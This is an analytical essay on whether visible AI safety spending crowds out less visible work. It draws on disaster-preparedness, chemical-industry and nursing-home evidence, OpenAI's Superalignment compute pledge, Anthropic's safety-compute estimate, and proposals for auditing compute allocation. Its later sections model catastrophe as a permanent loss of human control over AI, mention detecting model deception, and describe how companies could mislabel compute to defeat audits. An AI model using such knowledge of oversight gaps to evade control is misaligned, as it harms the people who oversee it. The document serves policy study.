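Yet preparedness spending appears to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. That 1% was $6.7 million, and 0.105% of average damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within four years. They then added the benefits in later cycles, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation of whatever the money had built, and reached a total of about $15 per dollar spent.

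The $15 estimate is uncertain, since the standard error they report implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first four years alone. It is also an average over past projects, and they point out that the next project would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 from expert estimates, and preparedness would be worth buying even at $4.

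The reason voters ignored preparedness spending is less clear. Preparedness is less visible than relief, but the evidence suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Healy and Malhotra separated relief payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, from collective relief, such as clearing debris, and found that voters rewarded only the payments. Visibility alone cannot explain this difference, because a cleared street is easy to see. Voters also did not reward large preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice than small ones. The researchers had no data on media coverage and could not test its effect. People who admire an AI developer's safety team rarely receive money from it, so the strongest finding on relief may have no counterpart in AI.

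Later research also disputes the idea that voters are simply uninterested in preparedness. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a report from Washington University in St. Louis, describes research in which people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages, not because they lacked experience with disasters. People may well support preparedness when asked but still vote on other grounds, in which case a politician gains little from funding it.

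Some evidence suggests that publicity can help. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. Attention seems to fade after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it.

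In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent $5.00 per person on disaster relief and $1.41 on preparedness. In the three years before the 2000 election, it spent $34.50 and $1.59. Preparedness spending fell to $1.00 before the 1992 election but recovered by 2000, and the largest increase in relief, between the 1992 and 1996 elections, came with a slight rise in preparedness. That pattern fits a flexible budget better than a fixed one, in which more relief would mean less preparedness. FEMA officials told the researchers that the emphasis on relief grew partly because critics of earlier disasters had focused on failures to help victims afterwards. Their account supports the idea that officials respond to observers, but it doesn't show that relief took money from preparedness.

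Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell again before the 2004 election, to $0.53 per person. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Preparedness spending rose to $3.55 per person if it includes the new grants to fire departments, many of which paid for equipment that also helps in natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra describe airport security as "highly observable and salient" and suggest that it may have received too much attention. They did not estimate how many lives it saved, so the claim that its visibility attracted too much money remains a conjecture.

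### A public pledge in the chemical industry

AI developers often respond to criticism with published promises, as the chemical industry did after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company had reason to worry about the conduct of the rest. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside checks, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

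King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, calculated how much a plant of each size and industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

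Companies with well-known names or dirtier plants than normal were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have acted as a smokescreen, since outsiders who could not tell careful members from careless ones had less reason to press the careless ones. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. One explanation they offer is that the programme directed outside attention towards the companies that had not joined.

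The evidence that membership slowed improvement is fragile. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

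Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a more negative conclusion using more data, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To account for differences between companies that join a programme and those that don't, they used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. One was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year.

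The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants per year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members to non-members with similar observed characteristics, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

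The smaller estimate seems safer to rely on. A slide presentation of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* shows that members had more recorded accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants per year against 1.12. The larger estimate therefore implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants per year without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. That estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents is not significant at all.

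If the programme did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, the likely reason is that members stood to gain from preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safer plants save their owners liability and insurance costs, and that much of the improvement can come from management attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution required expensive new equipment and often brought no profit. Companies had to publish their emissions, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about ownership fits this pattern better than a simple preference for visible work does. A pledge by an AI developer might likewise do more to secure its models than to protect people outside the company.

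The pledge appears to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others after Bhopal, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had set up its programme. If members were having fewer accidents, observers may have been right to be reassured about safety, but they had less reason to be reassured about pollution.

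Criticism seems to have improved the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to the findings by saying that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. Lenox told the same newspaper that the industry had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. By 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He writes that programmes that work usually have independent checks and some outside force, such as the threat of regulation, to discipline members. A weak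 pledge can therefore be useful in a way that a study of its first decade will miss, because it gives critics something specific to measure and complain about.

### Published scores and unpublished quality

In 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began to publish some of the quality measures that its inspectors collected at nursing homes, but not others. According to a study reviewed by IZA World of Labor, homes improved on the published measures and became significantly worse on the unpublished ones. Families could not see this decline, but the researchers could because they had both sets of measures from the same inspections. They lacked the data to say whether residents were worse off overall.

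This is the closest parallel to the worry about AI developers, since the reward came from public attention rather than a wage. It also shows that published scores can improve care in the areas they cover. Those improvements may have outweighed the loss elsewhere if the agency chose to publish the measures that mattered most to residents' health.

Other studies found that rewarding some outcomes did not worsen the unrewarded ones. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which teacher bonuses improved the rewarded results without worsening the others. They also cite research on American health plans in which paying for performance had no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded care. Hospitals under a similar scheme already had to publish their quality measures, which may be why adding payments changed little there.

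Measuring more things is an obvious response to the nursing-home result, and it has had mixed success elsewhere. At an international law firm in the IZA World of Labor review, partners who earned commission on their billable hours neglected training and mentoring. When the firm cut the commission and added a bonus for those activities, partners spent more time on them. A British distributor of plumbing and heating products judged its branches on 16 equally weighted measures. Sales rose, but so did costs, and profits increased only in branches with experienced managers. The designers had been unable to agree on a shorter list, and managers could not tell from the scorecard how to trade one measure against another. Observers who grade AI developers on many safety measures could create the same difficulty.

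### From these fields to AI developers

The table sets this evidence against the three claims about visible safety work.

| Evidence | Observers reward visibility | Effort shifts away from less visible work | The shift leaves outcomes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory bonus (Hong and colleagues) | Not tested, since the researchers set the reward | Yes, among workers on a fixed wage | Quality fell, but the number of good units rose |
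| Disaster spending (Healy and Malhotra) | Partly; voters rewarded relief, but only as payments to individuals | Weak evidence; relief grew almost sevenfold by 2000, while preparedness dipped and then recovered | Too little preparedness was costly, but voters may not have caused the shortage |
| Responsible Care and pollution (King and Lenox; Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) | Indirectly, through less damage to the industry's reputation | Not measured | Members did no better than others, and perhaps worse |
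| Responsible Care and accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) | As above | Not measured | No; accidents probably fell |
| Nursing-home measures (IZA World of Labor) | Not tested directly | Yes, judging by quality on unpublished measures | Unknown |

The second claim has the best support, from the studies of factories and nursing homes. None of the studies shows, in one setting, the whole chain from what observers reward, to what an organisation neglects, to a rise in total harm.

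Repeating such a study on AI developers would be very difficult because there are so few of them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data included 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years, or about 1.3 per 100 plants per year, yet their main result reached only the 10% significance level. Ten AI developers with the same rate would have one serious accident about every eight years. Catastrophes should be much rarer, and a single one could outweigh everything else in the data. King and Lenox also relied on a law requiring plants to report their emissions, and they said a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

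The distortion might be weaker in AI in one respect, because there are only a few leading developers. Chemical companies could hide behind a shared reputation because the public did not tell them apart, whereas observers know the leading AI developers by name and can compare what each has promised.

A levee built this year will still hold back water in ten years, and much of the estimated return on disaster preparedness comes from those later years. AI changes quickly, so a defence designed for one generation of models may fail against the next. If preparedness depreciated by 50% a year instead of 6%, a dollar spent on it would be worth about $1.50 rather than $15 under Healy and Malhotra's formula. Some less visible safety work, such as access controls, probably lasts longer than that, but much of it needs continual renewal, as do estimates of how much risk it prevents.

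## Compute pledges and named safety teams

Most evidence about AI developers comes from individual cases and from figures the developers publish themselves. The best-documented case is OpenAI's promise to give a large share of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to do this, and it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

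The main account of what happened in between is Kahn's (2024) *Fortune* investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, which relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

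OpenAI's pledge gave a specific percentage but left important terms undefined. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity then, and its capacity doubled every six months (an invented rate). Reserving 20 units throughout would have satisfied the most generous of the three readings, but would have amounted to only 5% of OpenAI's capacity after one year and 1.25% after two.

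OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured, but many people understood the pledge to be larger. Even Shapira, who was criticising OpenAI in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, restated it within weeks as 20% of the company's compute resources, leaving out that limit. A round percentage is easier to remember than the total it refers to.

Some accounts also say that the team actually received 1% to 2%, and attribute the figure to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) is a discussion of that investigation with its two reporters. The figure calls for caution because the same numbers appear in Kahn's article as one source's guess at what the pledge might have allowed, not as a measurement. It is also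 hard to interpret without knowing the date and the total compute it refers to. In the invented example, a team that received 5 units under the "5% a year" reading would have had about 1.6% of OpenAI's capacity after ten months, when Superalignment ended. A share of 1% to 2% of all compute at that date could therefore fit that reading. The same percentage of the July 2023 total would fit only the reading that left most of the compute to the fourth year.

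The anonymous sources were close to the team and could know first-hand what it received and which requests managers turned down. They were less likely to know the executives' reasons or OpenAI's total compute, which is needed to calculate any percentage. The six had worked together and may also have formed a shared view, and they spoke just after the team had lost both its leaders. They had good reason to withhold their names, since they feared losing their jobs or equity that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from critics.

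Two details make the sources' account more credible. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources also disagreed about when the trouble started, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were repeating an agreed story. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while one said it had been there from the beginning.

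OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike on social media. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work for future ones. In Kahn's account of the reply, they gave no figure for the team's compute, though one could have settled much of the dispute.

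The team therefore probably received much less than 20% while it existed. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI made the promise to an effort, not to a particular team, so it could in principle still keep it by funding similar research elsewhere in the company. Dissolving the team made that much harder to check, because no group remained that could say what it had received.

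The Superalignment case is weak evidence that visible safety work crowds out less visible safety work. Superalignment was itself highly visible, and by Leike's account it lost out to products, not to log review or access controls. The case does suggest that a developer can get credit for announcing a safety measure and then underfund it, as long as observers can see the promise but not whether it was kept.

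### When a team loses its name

Superalignment ended when both its leaders resigned and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25 within the company. At least six other safety researchers, from several teams, had left in the preceding months. Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute. Researchers who move to other groups can keep working on the same problems, but they compete for chips with their new colleagues' projects and have no leader whose job is to defend a shared compute budget.

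OpenAI later ended two other teams whose names suggested long-term caution. AGI Readiness advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would split up. Its economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, other members joined other teams, and Brundage arranged to pass some projects to Mission Alignment, a small group that OpenAI had set up the month before under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment in February 2026. It made Achiam chief futurist, moved the other half-dozen or so members elsewhere in the company, and called the change a routine reorganisation.

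OpenAI's explanation may be accurate. A safety researcher inside a product group may influence more decisions than one in a separate team that product managers can ignore. A reorganisation can also increase safety work, as it may have done when developers moved staff to security after the incidents of 2026. But an AGI Readiness project that passed to Mission Alignment would have lost its team twice in about sixteen months, and only internal records could show whether anybody finished it.

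An outsider trying to tell a reorganisation from a cut would need to know whether the same people still work on the same problems, how much compute they get, and whether anyone must listen to them before a release. The departures and the reports of refused requests suggest a real cut for Superalignment, but evidence of that kind is missing for the other two teams. The number of safety teams a company has opened or closed is therefore a poor measure of its safety work.

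### Six per cent of a different total

Three years after OpenAI's pledge, its rival Anthropic published an estimate of how much compute it was already using for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, proposed that developers report how much of their research AI itself performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety, and the share was about 12% within the research that AI carried out.

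Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic does less than a third of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI promised to use, over four years, 20% of all the compute it had secured by a certain date, including compute it would use to serve customers. Anthropic's figure is a share of the compute that went into R&D in one week. OpenAI's pledge was for a single research programme, the control of superintelligent AI, while Anthropic's figure covers safety work more broadly. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment (giving models the intended aims), interpretability (studying how they work inside) and evaluation as examples of this work.

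The percentage of compute that a company gives to safety depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A company that gave 6% of its R&D compute to safety would be giving 4.5% of all its compute in the first case and 3% in the second, although its safety researchers might have the same number of chips in both.

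Journalists were soon confused again about what the percentages were shares of. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. Computing resources are a larger total than R&D compute, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave the 12% as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven research, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. Reuters and Mint both describe it as the safety share of AI-driven research, which seems the better reading.

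Anthropic's figure is also only an estimate. Gan notes that it depends on best-effort labels for a single week, which may not have been typical. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both less likely to do something harmful and easier to sell. A less cautious company could count all such work as safety, which could double its published safety share without changing what anyone does.

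Even an honest and consistent count of safety compute would measure an input. Two teams may use the same number of chips, but one may discover a way to detect deception while the other repeats an uninformative experiment. Some valuable safety work also needs very little compute. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic itself warned that some safety research depends more on human expertise. For example, an engineer may use almost no compute to find a hole in the system that isolates a model under test. A developer that moved staff from such work to large safety experiments would report a higher safety share of its compute.

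Pledges can also come from companies that supply AI developers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (October 2026) reported that the chip maker had promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. Groups led by Oxford and University College London, along with Imperial College, will study the safety of AI agents, the security of openly available models and defences against real-world threats. Nvidia is providing computing capacity rather than money, so the researchers can't spend it on salaries if they need staff more than chips. The amount of computing they receive also depends on how Nvidia prices it. Cloud companies in the UK will supply the capacity, but at the time of the report Nvidia had not yet settled which ones or on what terms.

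This pledge should be easier to verify than OpenAI's because the recipients work at universities. They should be able to say publicly whether the compute arrived, whereas Superalignment's staff risked their equity by criticising their employer. If the universities could not otherwise have afforded the research, the pledge also adds to the total amount done, and it takes no resources from a developer's own log reviewers.

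| Figure | What it covers | Total it refers to | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% | Research on controlling superintelligent AI | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Promise |
| Anthropic, about 6% | All work it labelled as safety | Compute used for AI R&D | One week in July 2026 | Own estimate |
| Nvidia, $250 million | Safety research by British universities | None, as it is a dollar value | Five years | Promise |

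### What extra safety compute could achieve

Knowing a developer's safety share would be more useful if someone could say how much risk it removes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that gives an answer under explicit assumptions. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. One company devotes 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI, has the following probability per month if it has not happened already:

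hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace of progress] × *e*^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the best model. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of each month spent at that level, and *k*(*F*) is the danger of moving up to a more capable one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales both dangers down. Each month of research adds 0.086 × *y*(*s*) to that stock, where *s* is the safety share and

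*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second half does need compute, and the square root means that the company learns less from each extra unit than from the one before. At the original 5% share, knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months, with capability and pace held fixed. Raising the share to 14.8% shortens this to about six months.

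The company can sustain a safety share of at most 14.8% if the compute comes entirely from customers and they give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the period. In Gan's main scenario, that share cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Using more of the compute early reduces the probability further for the same loss to customers. The best schedule he tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and falls to 5% by the middle of the capability range. It cuts the probability to 51%, or from 25% to about 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less by giving up compute early because the company then has less of it and its models are weaker.

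This suggests another problem with OpenAI's wording, which could be read as leaving most of the compute until the fourth year, the opposite of the timing the model supports. The model can't be used to estimate how much harm such a delay would have done in 2023, because OpenAI had not reached the start of the takeoff period.

The large fall in risk follows from assumptions about how well safety research works. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, adapting another judgement from the same example. He calls the results a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real probability. Someone who thinks current safety research is mostly ineffective would assume lower productivity and get a much smaller benefit.

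The model also counts all safety compute as real safety research, but the worry about visible spending is that some of it would not be. Two calculations using his equations, neither of which is in his paper, show how much this matters. If half of the compute added in going from 5% to 14.8% did nothing for safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 65%. If none of it did anything, the probability would stay at 75% and customers would still lose the same services.

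The second calculation concerns crowding out. If all the added compute is useful, but the attention it receives draws people away from learning that needs no dedicated compute, that learning would have to fall by about 72% to cancel the benefit of the higher share. This seemingly wide margin depends on the assumption that such learning accounts for half of progress at the start. The calculation also leaves out access controls and other protections that prevent harm without adding to knowledge.

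A percentage pledge doesn't specify which activity will give up the compute. Gan finds that taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time by slowing progress, but it delays better models for customers. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research no longer needs it. With his main assumptions, capability research is the cheaper source if customers could use less than 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff period. It is also cheaper if research initially uses more than 64% of compute, regardless of how much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which points towards slowing research. However, that 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be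 below 64%.

### Committing before anyone knows what works

A developer might object that it can't sensibly fix a safety share years before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tested this objection with 13 versions of the model, which differed in how fast safety research reduces danger, whether its lessons carry over to stronger AI systems, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period, among other things. A regulator had to choose one constant division of compute that would stay within the limits on cost and delay in all 13 versions. Gan then compared its result in each version with that of the best constant division for a regulator who knew which version was true.

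In the ten versions where safety work did not also make models more capable, committing early raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points over the informed choice at the main budget. The difference is small because the cost of a given division doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions fit the budget. Among those, the one that reduces risk the most is also nearly the same however well the research works.

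In the other three versions, safety research also speeds up capability, and an early commitment raised the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points if all spare compute could go to customers once the frontier was finished. The commitment requires too little safety work in these versions. The research improves models enough to offset part of the resources it uses, so the regulator could have required more of it, but had to choose a share that would also be feasible without this benefit.

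Only the disadvantage of not knowing which version is true is small. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the same rule leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. Even when the regulator knows everything, constant shares do worse than early spending, by nearly seven points in the main scenario. A developer that wanted to commit early could promise a share that starts high and falls when its models pass agreed milestones, though observers might mistake the planned fall for a broken promise.

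Gan assumes that outsiders can observe how the company uses compute, that a regulator can enforce the division, and that the company has no aims of its own. None of these assumptions held in the Superalignment case. He acknowledges that developers don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need. Anthropic says in its registration statement for investors that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

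### How an outside check might work

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what such accounts could look like. They would be used to verify an agreement under which companies slow AI development by moving compute away from making models more capable. The accounts would also show how much compute was left for safety.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records how many hours the chips ran and puts the job in one of four categories: R&D, serving customers, internal use of models, or monitoring. It also records who or what started the job, the type of chip, the period, and details such as the code or the amount of text processed. For research jobs, the log links to any jobs and AI agents they launched, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its source.

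The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which Soni describes as covering work that served both purposes equally, so Anthropic's safety share would probably be lower under this scheme even if its research stayed the same. The company also estimates how much of its compute sits idle.

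Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse by customers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |

The 4% of total compute in the last row is about 6% of the company's R&D compute. If misuse checks count as safety, the share of total compute rises to 8%. The company could truthfully publish any of these three figures. "Non-capabilities" also isn't quite the same as "safety", since research can fail to make models safer even if it doesn't make them more capable.

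The company then publishes a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the overall division of compute, the method, the rates used to convert between chips, known mistakes and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, weighted toward those that use more compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible.

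Random sampling makes relabelling riskier. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities went to capabilities work, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description. The sample would also provide very little information about work that needs few chips. A project to tighten access controls that used 0.1% of the category's compute would appear in about one report in 33, so a developer that dropped it would probably publish the same report.

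Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Auditors would have to guard against executives who lie and against employees who conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen also warn of Goodhart's law, since the published figure could become inaccurate without anyone intending to deceive. Two of their biggest concerns are that a company could use outside compute that its own records miss, and that it could classify capabilities work as something else. A research manager who wants a project approved under a tight limit has an incentive to focus on its safety benefits. As a partial remedy, they would have companies state explicitly that they are not using unrecorded outside compute or misclassifying capabilities work. They also expect chief executives and boards to check their companies' figures more carefully if they could be liable for errors.

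Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but the proposed design still needs a trial at a real company. In their example, an agreement to slow down would cut capabilities work from 66% of compute (including the customer use that feeds back into training) to 20%. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error would be too small to hide that change but larger than the company's entire 4% for non-capabilities R&D. An audit could then confirm that a company had slowed down without showing whether its safety research had doubled or disappeared.

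### Minimum shares

Several current proposals would replace voluntary pledges with a required minimum. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes rules on how companies allocate compute, which Gan describes as minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. He also cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D spending. Another figure under discussion is 25%.

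The total from which the percentage is taken matters as much as the percentage itself. The hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's example would have to raise non-capabilities research from 4% to 17% of all its compute to meet a minimum of 25% of R&D compute, and to 25% if the minimum applied to all compute. If misuse checks counted towards the minimum, the company would already have 8%. Companies would presumably lobby harder over these definitions than over the headline number, which is what the public would notice.

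A minimum share would enlarge the compute part of the safety budget, so it avoids the simplest kind of crowding out, in which a fixed budget is only reallocated. It could still draw experienced staff away from work that needs little compute, because somebody has to design and run the additional experiments. If the company can't hire enough researchers, the easiest ways to comply are to run larger versions of existing experiments or to relabel other work as safety. Raising the minimum gradually would give the company time to hire, although Gan's results support starting high.

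AI Futures Project is more hopeful than Shlegeris about regulating risk directly. It thinks a well-run system of this kind would be ideal because it would reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods. But risk assessments are subjective, and the group considers this approach less robust if the government is incompetent or acts in bad faith. Although a compute share is a cruder target, two inspectors are more likely to agree on it.

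A requirement can also apply only when there is a particular danger. IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would reduce the dangerous activity without requiring the company to find useful safety experiments for all the chips it freed.

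The most prominent recent government agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with checks by internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee. As Gan points out, the accord sets no minimum for safety compute and leaves open which other uses of compute would have to shrink to make room for it.

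## Audits of published frameworks and commitments

A developer's compute share shows how much it spends on safety, but not how it would respond if one of its models turned out to be dangerous. Developers describe that response in their safety frameworks and in promises to governments. Three outside groups have recently graded these promises, but had to rely mainly on what the companies chose to publish.

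### What a safety framework contains

In most frameworks, the developer names the dangers it will watch for, usually two to four, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that would require stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it can produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months.

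The developer then describes how it will test for these abilities, and how often. Naver, a South Korean company, promises a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The developer next sets out the safeguards for each threshold: security against theft of the model weights, limits on what users can do, and evidence that the model won't act against the developer's wishes. Finally, it explains what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready, who makes that decision and who checks it.

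Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would write one, and others joined later. Twelve have written one, but six signatories, including the French company Mistral, had not when researchers last counted. California's SB 53 has since made companies liable for fines of up to $1 million if they violate their own published frameworks.

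### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

A team of risk-management researchers scored all twelve frameworks in an audit last updated in March 2026. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the company never mentioned to 100% for an exemplary provision. Firm promises earned more than discretionary ones, so "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher made the initial judgements for the first three areas and another for governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency.

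The twelve companies' total scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would reach 51%, so most developers could improve their documents a great deal without devising anything new. Scoring above 51% would require provisions that none of the twelve has published.

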